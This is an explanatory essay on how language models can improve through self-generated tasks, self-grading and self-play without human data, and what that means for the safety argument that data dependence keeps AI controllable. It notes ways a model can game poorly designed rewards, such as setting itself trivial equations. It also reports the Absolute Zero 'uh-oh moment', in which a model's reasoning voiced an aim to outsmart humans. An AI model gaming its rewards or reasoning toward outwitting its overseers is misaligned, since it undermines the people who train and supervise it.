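# Which feedback signals let AI systems improve without human data, and what that means for control

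## What do AI systems take from human data, and what could replace it?

Human data is anything people make that developers use to train AI systems: text, demonstrations, tasks, answers and ratings. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned most of what they know from it. In recent years developers have also trained systems by having them attempt a task, scoring the result with a program or a measurement, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Information about how good an output was is called a feedback signal, and it need not come from a person. How far signals from other sources can replace human data affects how fast AI will improve. It also matters for safety, because one reassuring argument about AI is that a system that has to learn from people cannot become very different from them.

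### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) that turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. A token is a piece of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text, most of it human writing from the web. At each position, the network assigns some probability p to the true next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce −log p, which is large when p is small and zero when p is 1. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. The next word of a chemistry exercise depends on chemistry, so a network that becomes good at prediction also learns a good deal of chemistry.

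Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given an exam question, it may well produce more exam questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's responses and training favours the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human rater with a program, such as one that compares a maths answer with the known answer or runs tests on code.

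Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a rough idea of how much data and time each training stage takes, because the institute published every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion more from a mix rich in maths, code and question answering. Post-training comes next and uses example responses, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The larger model took about 47 days to reach a finished base model and about 9 more for post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining text. Some of that data was already machine-written, since Ettinger and colleagues used synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning.

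However, token counts understate how much the later stages contribute to capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data.

### Policy, reward and episode

Reinforcement learning has a small vocabulary of its own. The policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do. In a language model the policy is the model itself, which gives each possible response some probability. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, say from a maths problem to a final answer, or from an open spreadsheet to a filed report. The reward is the number that the attempt earns. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to raise the average reward. For verifiable rewards Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025),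 in *Absolute Zero*, write the quantity to maximise as

J(θ) = E[ r(y, y*) ]

where y* is the known answer to a task from some collection, y is the response that the policy produces, r is the reward (typically 1 if y matches y* and 0 if it does not), and E is the average over tasks and responses.

In practice, a model attempts the same task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the update favours whatever the better attempts did. Barber and Denain describe this process in *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, drawing on 18 people in the industry. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing because there are no better attempts to favour. Several of the people they consulted therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

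This requirement is hard to meet because the reward is a single number for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, and it doesn't show how to do better. A model that starts with no relevant ability would score zero indefinitely. It must first be able to succeed occasionally, and language models have gained that ability from human text.

### Four things that people supply

People supply four separable things in AI training: prior knowledge, through the text behind the base model; the tasks; the answers, or verdicts on the system's attempts; and the design of the scoring, which means deciding what counts as success and how much reward each outcome gets. A method can take some of these from people and not others, so asking only whether it uses human data does not help much.

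A model can learn to solve equations such as x² − 5x + 6 = 0 with varying amounts of human data. In the version that takes the most human work, people write both the equations and the worked solutions, and the model imitates them. A developer can instead keep only the final answers, 2 and 3, and check the model's answers against them. Even those aren't needed, since a program can substitute the model's answer into the equation and check that the left side equals zero. If the model also writes its own equations, nobody has written a problem or a solution for the training run, and the developer might advertise the method as "zero data".

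Even when a program scores a model's solutions to equations, the model has already trained on algebra textbooks in its pretraining text, and a person has designed the score. The score is easy to get wrong. If the program checks only that a submitted number satisfies the equation, a model that stops after finding one root of a quadratic gets full marks and never learns to look for the second. If the model is rewarded for solving equations it writes itself, it can keep setting itself trivial ones such as x = 4. A person has to notice these flaws and write a better rule.

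Published methods look much like the example. *LADDER* (2025) describes a system for solving integrals in which people collect a set of hard problems, the model writes trees of progressively easier variants, and a numerical calculation checks its answers. People no longer supply the answers or write most of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues, whose subtitle includes the words "zero data", went further by having one model both propose and solve the tasks. As proposer, it writes short programs with inputs. As solver, it works out, for example, what a program will output, and a Python interpreter runs the program to check the answer. To prevent the x = 4 problem, the scheme gives the proposer no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right. For any other task, the reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a task solved in two attempts out of eight yields 0.75. The scheme also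 deducts half a point for wrong answers in the right format and a full point for bad formatting.

| Method | Prior knowledge | Tasks | Answers or verdicts | Design of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | Human text | People | People, step by step | People |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer key | Human text | People | People, final answer only | People |
| LADDER | Human text | People collect the hardest, model writes variants | Numerical check | People |
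| Absolute Zero | Human text | Model | Python interpreter | People |

The outer columns never change. *Absolute Zero* shows that the prior knowledge matters too. It applied the same procedure to two 7-billion-parameter base models, one general and one with extra training on code. The code model began 3.6 points behind on mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Since the new "data" was generated the same way in both runs, the difference came from the models' earlier training.

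Developers can remove more of the human data in board games. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go without any human games, though people still gave it the rules and decided that winning was the aim. For language models, developers are increasingly buying large numbers of tasks and graders from people. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task.

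### The case for moving beyond human data

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, make the best-known argument that AI must move beyond learning from human data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). In what they call the era of simulation, systems such as AlphaZero discovered their own strategies, but only on closed problems with one precisely defined reward. The era of human data produced systems that could handle a much wider range of tasks, since text contains examples of almost everything people do, but in their view these systems lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect an era of experience to combine this range with discovery, as agents (systems that take actions over many steps) learn mainly from the results of what they do.

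They start from the claim that human data is running out. They write that most sources good enough to improve a strong system have "either already been, or soon will be consumed", and that progress from imitating people is slowing. They add that no amount of human text would contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. The essay sets out a research programme and does not measure the slowdown, though figures exist for the supply of text.

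*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from Epoch AI, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for text quality and for how much models can benefit from training on the same text several times. Based on the projected growth of training sets, the study found an 80 per cent chance that developers will be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. A commentary on the AI Index report, carried by The Living Library, still cited that range in 2026.

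How long the stock of human text lasts depends heavily on how developers use it. Training a model to a given quality takes the least computation at roughly 20 tokens per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). But a smaller model trained on more text can reach the same quality and costs less to run, so developers "overtrain". The smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, would need 12 billion tokens at that ratio. It received 36 trillion, 3,000 times as many, according to *Common Corpus* (2025). That is about an eighth of the estimated stock. Epoch AI calculated that the stock would last until 2028 without overtraining, until 2027 if developers overtrained their largest models fivefold, and until 2025 if they did so a hundredfold.

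There are two reasons to treat these dates with caution. First, in 2022 the same institute expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It moved the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can do better than curated collections, and that repeating data does little harm. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which is close to the superseded figure.) Second, progress would not stop once all the text was in use, because developers could keep enlarging models on the same text. Epoch AI estimates that this is equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computation before the gains level off. The estimate of the stock also leaves out video, private messages and machine-generated text. Silver and Sutton's premise still holds in a weaker form: the supply of new human text cannot keep growing as fast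 as computing power, and the shortage will be felt this decade.

Their second claim would matter even if the supply of text were unlimited. When an expert scores a proposed action, the score reflects what the expert expects to happen. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and argue that it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. The argument is stronger against imitation than against rating. People can often recognise a good proof or design that they could never have produced, so ratings can train a system to do somewhat better than its raters could. The ceiling is the point at which raters can no longer recognise better work, and nobody knows in general how high that is.

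They argue that a grounded reward, one that comes from measured consequences, lifts the ceiling. A health assistant's reward would come from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, whereas today an expert might grade the advice before anyone has followed it. A language tutor's reward would come from exam results, and that of a system looking for stronger materials from tensile strength. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can provide the reward, as it did for DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with around a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more.

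Grounded rewards can still come from people. In Silver and Sutton's example, a person who eats a cake and reports that it was good supplies a grounded reward, because the judgement comes after the consequences. A chef who scores the recipe on paper supplies prejudgement. Grounded rewards replace prejudgement, but people still design the scoring, since someone has to choose heart rate over some other measure. Silver and Sutton want to keep that human role, and propose that users steer the choice of signals.

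Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning and raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. Older labs are also betting on reinforcement learning, but less exclusively. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, according to a press report that Barber and Denain cite.

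### Three forms of the data-dependence argument

If these bets fail and AI still needs human data, some people would see that as good news. The data-dependence argument is that this need keeps AI safe. It has three forms, which rely on different things that people supply, so one could be wrong and another right.

One argument is that a system that learns from people can go little further than what people know, and can improve no faster than people can write, set tasks and judge results. On this view, runaway improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems at an accelerating pace, would stall for lack of human data.

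Another view is that a model's behaviour will stay recognisable to people, and broadly decent, even as its abilities grow, because its character comes from human writing. The model began by predicting that writing, has absorbed human concepts, manners and values, and reasons in human language.

If a system can learn only from data that people provide, whoever provides the data controls what it can learn to do. Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training text, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a use of data curation. Governments could restrict who may obtain the data needed for the most capable systems.

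## What happens when a model learns only from its own output?

A model that merely imitates its own output gets worse. Models have done better when they also grade their output and learn from the answers that score well, though the gains often stop after a few rounds. Model-written text is the cheapest substitute for human data, and developers can generate as much of it as their computing budgets allow, so the shortage of human text would stop mattering if models could keep improving by training on their own output.

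### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one sentence in every thousand in a body of human text concerns a particular rare disease. A model learns that proportion correctly and then writes 1,000 sentences, which become the training data for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If none does, the second model learns a probability of zero for the disease and never writes about it. If any do, the disease could still be lost by chance in the next generation. Its share can rise as well as fall, but it can't recover from zero, so rare subjects drop out over many generations.

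Larger samples only shift the problem to rarer subjects. A sample of a million sentences is almost certain to mention the disease, but a subject that comes up once in a million has the same 37 per cent chance of vanishing. Common subjects last longer. With N sentences per generation, the chance that two randomly chosen sentences concern different subjects is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation, so it falls slowly when N is large. A real network also generalises beyond its sample and may give a missing subject some small probability, which delays the loss but doesn't restore the facts about the disease.

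Researchers call this process model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained successive models on the output of earlier ones, and the output quickly became less varied, with the rarest cases disappearing first. Others warned that machine-written text on the web would spoil later models' training data in the same way.

In a reply, also from 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that models collapse if each generation's output replaces the data that came before, but not if developers keep the original human data and add the new output to it.

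The reason is easiest to see with a model that only has to learn one average. Its first estimate, from a batch of real data, has an expected squared error of v. If every later model learns only from a fresh batch of its predecessor's output, each generation adds another v, so the error after t generations is tv. If each model instead learns from all the batches so far, the second batch is half of the pool and adds only v/4, the third is a third of the pool and adds v/9, and so on, so the total error never exceeds 1.65v.

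### Zenil's theorem

A newer and more ambitious result comes from Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, which uses model collapse to argue against runaway self-improvement. Let P be the true distribution of the data and Q the distribution that the current model has learned. The next model trains on the mix

P' = aP + (1 − a)Q

where a is the share that comes from outside the model. Training then picks whichever new Q fits P' best.

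With unlimited samples and a perfectly flexible model, any fixed outside share above zero is enough to keep shrinking the gap between Q and P. The gap is multiplied by 1 − a every round, so at a = 0.1 only 12 per cent of the original gap is left after 20 rounds. For a = 0, Zenil derives two kinds of damage. Variety falls, as in the disease example, and the model's average drifts at random, because each round adds a small error that no later round corrects. Zenil finds the same random drift when a starts high and shrinks towards zero. Several models that train on one another's output do no better in the long run, since nothing corrects the errors they share.

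A vanishing share of outside data does not always lead to collapse. If a developer keeps all the old data and adds each new model's output, the share of real data falls to a half, a third, a quarter and eventually almost nothing, yet the error stays bounded. Zenil treats this case, from the reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, as one in which the outside share stays above zero, which isn't quite right. The theorem assumes that the model-generated data in each round comes only from the latest model and that each round's random error stays about the same size, and keeping all the old data breaks both assumptions.

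The theorem's scope matters more for the question of whether AI can do without people. Zenil claims in the paper's subtitle that "the singularity is not near" without a different kind of method, because a self-improving system would rely less and less on outside signal. But the paper's definition of that signal includes "environmental feedback, simulator outcomes, or outputs validated by an external verifier". A model that learns to code by running its programs gets such feedback in every episode, even if no person is involved. The theorem applies only to systems cut off from all such feedback, and a system can do without people long before that happens. It therefore does not cover AlphaZero, or the method of Zhao and colleagues, in which one model sets and solves its own coding tasks.

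Zenil tries to close this gap by remarking that a verifier rescues the system only if its verdicts are perfect, which they are not outside formal settings, and that a learned judge would decay along with the model. These claims don't follow from the theorem, because a model that learns from grades no longer imitates everything it writes. Experiments have to settle how far such a model can improve, and researchers have now run quite a few.

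### Grading by majority vote

The simplest way for a model to grade itself is to answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Training then rewards the attempts that gave that answer. This works when the right answer is the most common one, even if most attempts are wrong.

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly, with 12, with probability 0.3, gives the wrong answer 15 with probability 0.4, and otherwise gives various other numbers. If it makes 1,000 attempts and the most common answer wins the vote, 15 wins almost every time. Each attempt that ends in 15 then earns a reward of 1, and each that ends in 12 earns 0. If one update doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, the probability of 15 rises from 0.40 to 0.57 and that of 12 falls from 0.30 to 0.21. After a second update, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.14. Taking more samples makes the problem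 worse because it reduces the chance that 12 wins by luck.

The same process can still raise a test score. Suppose that half the problems in a test are like this one, and that on the other half the right answer leads 0.4 to 0.3. A single attempt succeeds 35 per cent of the time. If training continues until the model always gives the answer that won the vote, it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, but it has stopped giving the right answer on half of the problems. Another round of voting on the same problems would not change the model, since every vote is now unanimous.

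The best-known system of this kind is R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built to run without any human tasks or answers. It starts with two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that attempts them. The Solver answers each question ten times. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|p − 1/2|

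which is highest when half of the answers agree. A penalty discourages near-duplicate questions. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree, and the Solver trains to match the vote. The two models take turns in this way for several rounds.

The lower limit of three is partly meant to remove badly posed questions, which get scattered answers. Without the filter, the Solver's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter measures agreement, so it cannot detect a common mistake. The problem with the answers 12 and 15 would usually pass the filter, and if four answers in ten agree on 15, the Challenger earns 0.8 for writing the problem.

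R-Zero nevertheless raised the average maths test score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds. (Questions from an untrained Challenger were enough to reach 45.0, so over a third of the gain did not depend on training the Challenger.) In the fourth round the average fell to 46.5. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. Larger models generally took longer to start declining, and none of the models fell back to its starting score.

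### How accurate are the votes?

Declining label accuracy is one likely reason for the later losses. VentureBeat reported that R-Zero's majority votes were right 79 per cent of the time in the first round and 63 per cent by the third, judged against a stronger language model. *AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper fall over five rounds and compares voting with its own stricter check. In this check, the model takes its two most common answers and solves the problem again twice, each time assuming that a different one of them is wrong. The system accepts a label only if the two new attempts agree.

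| Share of correct labels, per cent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERO's tasks, majority vote | 70.0 | 62.3 | 44.5 | 43.3 | 35.1 |
| AERO's tasks, solving again | 72.3 | 75.0 | 64.5 | 61.0 | 50.9 |

By the last round, nearly two votes in three were wrong. The tasks became harder each round as the system looked for questions at the edge of the model's ability, so this does not mean that the model had become worse at maths. The reference answers also came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, which makes its own mistakes on hard problems. Still, the trend is a problem for any plan to continue indefinitely, because the model's most common answer is least likely to be right on the difficult questions that the system seeks out.

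Training on such labels still helped. When Gao and colleagues replaced their check with plain voting, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score across their tests rose from 45.7 to 46.9 in the best of five rounds. With the check, the best round reached 48.5. Wrong labels may partly cancel out because they favour many different answers, while correct labels all favour the right one. The danger is greatest when the errors are systematic, as when a model has learned the wrong formula and applies it every time.

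Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, with their model's labels becoming more accurate over three rounds. Two differences in their set-up probably explain this. The model first trains on 2,000 easy problems with correct answers, which stay in the training data in every round. It then labels 18,000 harder problems from an existing collection, starting with those on which its attempts agree. Because the collection is fixed, the model labels more of it correctly as it improves, whereas R-Zero and AERO keep making new and harder problems.

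The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, rose from 38.5 to 50.6, slightly above the 49.5 it reached when trained on correct answers to all 20,000 problems. But all the problems and a tenth of the answers came from an existing dataset, so in Zenil's terms the outside share never fell to zero. The experiment is good evidence that developers can manage with far fewer answers, but it does little to show that they can do without them entirely.

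### Grading by confidence or with a judge

Some methods reward a model for confidence instead of using a vote. A common measure is entropy, −Σ p log p over the different answers, which is zero when the model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers spread out. Rewarding low entropy has much the same effect as voting, because the easiest way to reduce the spread is to give the most common answer more often, and a model that always answered 15 would get a perfect score. Yu and colleagues tested one such method, EMPO, which groups answers by meaning before measuring the spread. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average maths score from 38.5 to 44.3. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model, it added 1.8 points in maths and nothing in science.

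Neither method suits essays or advice, where two good answers rarely match. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, therefore use hints. A Proposer writes a request together with a hint, and a Generator answers once without the hint and once with it. The measure of a hint is

δ = average over tokens of [log p(token | request) − log p(token | request and hint)]

where the tokens are those of the answer without the hint. A large δ means that, having read the hint, the Generator finds its own first answer much less likely. The Proposer learns to write requests and hints with a large δ, and the Generator learns to prefer its hinted answers, so that in time it should write them unprompted. It trains only on pairs in the lower half of the δ range, because a very large shift may mean that the hint simply gave the answer away.

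G-Zero's gains after two rounds were small. The average over seven measures of chat, instruction following and maths rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Zero lowered both models' averages on the same tests, and although it improved Qwen's maths, it worsened its chat and instruction following. G-Zero's weak point is its assumption that hinted answers are better. A persuasive but false hint would also produce a large δ, and the loop has no way to detect the error. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method comes close to the best possible model, but their bound on the remaining gap grows with the number of pairs in which the hinted answer is worse.

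The third option is a learned judge, a separate model that scores each response. If the judge stays fixed, the Solver stops improving once the judge can no longer tell its good responses from its better ones. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) trains the judge as well, to avoid this limit. The judge can't be trained on its own scores, so *J-Zero* builds pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how it was produced. In some pairs, the Solver's answer is paired with one from the Challenger, which has never been trained to answer. In others, the Challenger splits a task into subtasks, the Solver answers each one, and the Challenger combines the results into a single answer, which is paired with an answer the Solver wrote in one go.

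J-Zero improved for all ten rounds that Chu and colleagues ran, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two in the same comparison. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 9.5 points on tests with checkable answers, from 44.9 to 54.4, and 11.2 points on open-ended tasks, from 9.6 to 20.8. This is the best evidence so far that self-grading doesn't have to stall almost immediately. But J-Zero doesn't quite learn from zero data, because its judge was an off-the-shelf reward model already trained on a large set of preferences between responses. When that judge was frozen, the model still gained 7.8 points on the checkable tests and 6.8 on the open-ended tasks, so most of the improvement came from what the judge could do at the start. Training the judge further added the rest.

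*MM-Zero* (2026) describes a loop similar to J-Zero for models that work with images as well as text, and it also kept improving. Its 8-billion-parameter model rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent on visual maths in three rounds. Average accuracy reached 56.6 per cent after five rounds, with no sign of levelling off. Five or ten rounds with small models are too few to show whether such gains continue for long.

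### Why self-grading helps at all

A model can learn from its own output because its ability can improve without new information. Zenil derives a formal limit on the information: training on its own samples cannot increase what a model holds about the true distribution P. But the number 8,633 already determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so working them out adds no information in this sense, yet someone who can work them out can do more than someone who can't. Similarly, a model's weights may contain what is needed for an answer that the model rarely produces.

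One way to get such answers is to use the model as a judge, since judging is often easier than producing. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. If a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one, it can learn from its own verdicts. J-Zero's subtasks rely on a similar idea, that a model solves several easy pieces more reliably than one hard whole. That advantage is not always there, however. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare answers assembled from subtasks with answers to the whole task. The assembled answers won only 21 per cent of comparisons in the first round and did not win more than half until the fourth, so before then most of the pairs trained the judge on the wrong preference. In later rounds the assembled answers won 70 to 80 per cent.

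Training can also make a model do reliably what it already does some of the time. For example, voting can turn an answer that comes up in four attempts out of ten into one that comes up every time. But an answer that never comes up cannot win a vote, which limits what the model can learn this way. Gao and colleagues offer this limit as one explanation for why their gains levelled off by the fifth round, especially in their smallest model. They suggest that the training refines patterns of reasoning already in the weights until little is left to refine.

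Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, measured where that limit lies for programming problems. Their system starts with one hard problem and no way to check solutions to it, so it writes easier problems that lead up to it and practises on those. In one case, the hard problem was to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of a given size containing that number. The system practised on exercises such as counting how many numbers each divisor divides. For each practice problem, a proposer first writes a program and then a problem statement to fit it. Running the program supplies the correct outputs, and a solver earns a reward if its own program produces the same outputs.

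Practice on easier problems raised the success rate by 35 percentage points on problems that the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B had solved sometimes, but in less than 70 per cent of attempts. Voting among programs by their output did about as well when the correct behaviour was the most common one. When the correct behaviour came second, as in the example with 12 and 15, voting did much worse, while practice still helped. Practice brought almost no gain on problems where the model's initial success rate was 10 per cent or less. The system also had more outside help than the paper's subtitle, "Scaling without a Verifier", suggests. A Python interpreter checks every practice solution, though not solutions to the target problem, and its results do not depend on the model's own judgement.

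Facts are harder to get out of a model than skills, since it can't recall or deduce the date of an obscure battle it has never read about. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives both the proposer and the solver a search engine. The proposer looks up documents, writes questions with answers that those documents support, and gets the highest reward when exactly one of the solver's attempts is right. At 3 billion parameters, the resulting model averaged 0.326 on seven question-answering tests, against 0.327 for Search-R1, a comparable system trained on curated questions and answers. At 7 billion, the averages were 0.372 for Dr. Zero and 0.384 for Search-R1. Nobody wrote questions or answers for Dr. Zero's training run, but the facts still came from outside documents.

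## How far does self-play work beyond board games?

In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself or on tasks those copies set. In board games, this has taken a program from random moves to superhuman strength. Language models can do something similar by setting themselves tasks, and the best such systems now come close to models trained on human-written tasks. But their gains are much smaller than in board games and often level off early.

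### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights start out random, so its first estimates are worthless. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program improves them.

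Before each move, the program searches by running 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. The search favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to promising positions, or that it has seldom tried. The share of simulations that begin with a given move becomes that move's new probability, π. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of only 0.05. If the first few simulations of the sacrifice reach positions with a high v, the search keeps returning to it and may try it in 480 of the 800 simulations, which makes its π 0.6.

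The program chooses moves for both sides in proportion to π until the game ends, and the rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the possible moves. (A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large.) The first part brings the estimate v closer to the actual result. The second part brings p closer to π, so the probability of the sacrifice rises from 0.05 towards 0.6. The next search starts from better guesses and can find still better moves.

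Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *AlphaZero* (2018) that training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi (Japanese chess) and 13 days for Go. The program overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after 4 hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the finished version won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined only about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. The training times are short because of the hardware. The chess run used 5,000 specialised chips to play 44 million games, or about 1,360 a second.

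### Why board games suit self-play

AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game, so it could compute the position after any sequence of moves, which its search requires. The rules also determined the score at the end of every game, so there was no judge that the system could mislead.

In self-play, the program's opponent was always about as strong as the program itself. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and can't tell which moves were better. Against a copy of itself, a program wins about as often as it loses, so the results help separate good play from bad. The copy improves at the same rate, which keeps the games even. Each game also took so little computation that the program could play millions.

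Most uses of language lack the fixed rules and final scores of board games. For example, no rule determines how a reader will respond to an essay, and no score settles how good it was. Coding is closer to a board game because running a short program takes little compute and gives a definite result. But it has no natural opponent, so a proposer takes that role and earns a reward for giving the solver tasks of the right difficulty. The tasks should then get harder as the solver improves, which researchers call an automatic curriculum.

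### Absolute Zero's three types of task

Absolute Zero, a method by Zhao and colleagues, builds its tasks from a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program that returns the second-largest number in a list would return 4 for the input [3, 9, 4].

In a deduction task, the model sees the program and the input and must work out the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and must find an input that produces it. Many answers are correct, since [4, 7] also gives 4, so Python runs the program on the model's answer and compares the outputs. In an induction task, the model sees several input-output pairs and a short description, and must write the program. Python tests it on pairs the model has not seen, so a program that only hard-codes the visible pairs fails.

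For deduction and abduction, the model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. It stores the valid ones. Each time the model proposes a new program, the system shows it a few stored ones and instructs it to write something different. For induction, the model takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description. The collection grew from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

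All three types of task helped. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on deduction alone, it averaged 43.3 across coding and maths tests, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Without the stored examples, it averaged 43.8.

### How hard should the tasks be?

Absolute Zero's proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if that rate is 0 or 1. Other methods give the highest reward at a success rate of one half. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (Yu, Chen and Tan, 2026) describes one such system, LURE, where the reward is the success rate or the failure rate, whichever is smaller, minus a deduction for repetitive tasks. Before that deduction, the two rules give the same reward when the solver succeeds at least half the time. As the success rate drops from one half towards 0, Absolute Zero's reward rises and LURE's falls.

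| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero's reward | LURE's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero rewards the proposer most, on average, for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. The reward is the fraction of the solver's eight attempts that fail, or zero if all eight fail. An almost impossible task can therefore earn a high reward, but it usually earns nothing. If the solver's true success rate on a task is p, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26.

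The argument for a success rate of one half is that the solver needs both successes and failures to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is over 99 per cent when p is one half and 66 per cent when p is one eighth.

Yet two tasks with the same success rate can teach very different things, and the evidence that rewarding the proposer matters much is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and didn't reward the proposer, the average score fell by only 1.4 points. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with a coding model and three random starts, though the version without a proposer reward ran only once, so small differences mean little. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty gave 56.9 per cent on coding, against 55.0 without the reward, and 47.7 on maths, against 48.0. Most of the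 benefit apparently came from a steady supply of checkable tasks.

CompassPlay's reward favours tasks that would change the solver's weights in the same direction as training on a set of 32 maths problems with solutions. This raised the coding score to 58.4 and the maths score to 50.4, but it required adding a little outside data back into training.

### What Absolute Zero gained

Absolute Zero's gains grew with the size of the model. The average score across coding and maths tests rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter coding model, 10.2 for a 7-billion one and 13.2 for a 14-billion one. On tasks like those they practised, the smallest model appeared to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker general model, gained only 3.2 points.

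Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4 across coding and maths, compared with 48.6 for the best similar model trained on curated problems. However, most of the similar models had trained on only one of the two subjects. On coding, Absolute Zero scored 61.6 and the best of them 61.3, but on maths it scored 39.1 and the best of them 45.8. Starting from a general base model, Absolute Zero averaged 46.8, while training the same base model on 57,000 curated maths problems gave 48.6. Tasks the model made itself were therefore nearly as good as curated ones, but the results don't show that they were better.

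The transfer from coding to maths is more impressive. Absolute Zero trained only on coding tasks, yet the 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 15.2 points in maths. Zhao and colleagues compare this with an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on curated coding problems. The comparison is a little unfair because most of those models started from a version that already scored 37.0 in maths and had less room to improve. But even the two that started from the same coding model gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points.

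Training also produced what Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". In its written reasoning, the Llama model stated an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers report several such passages and conclude that these systems still need human oversight. Such a sentence is weak evidence of what a model would do. The proposer earns more for tasks the solver usually fails, so the model may only have been describing that role. The episode does show a gap in the method, because the reward depends on tasks, answers and formatting and does nothing to discourage alarming reasoning.

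### Does playing games improve reasoning?

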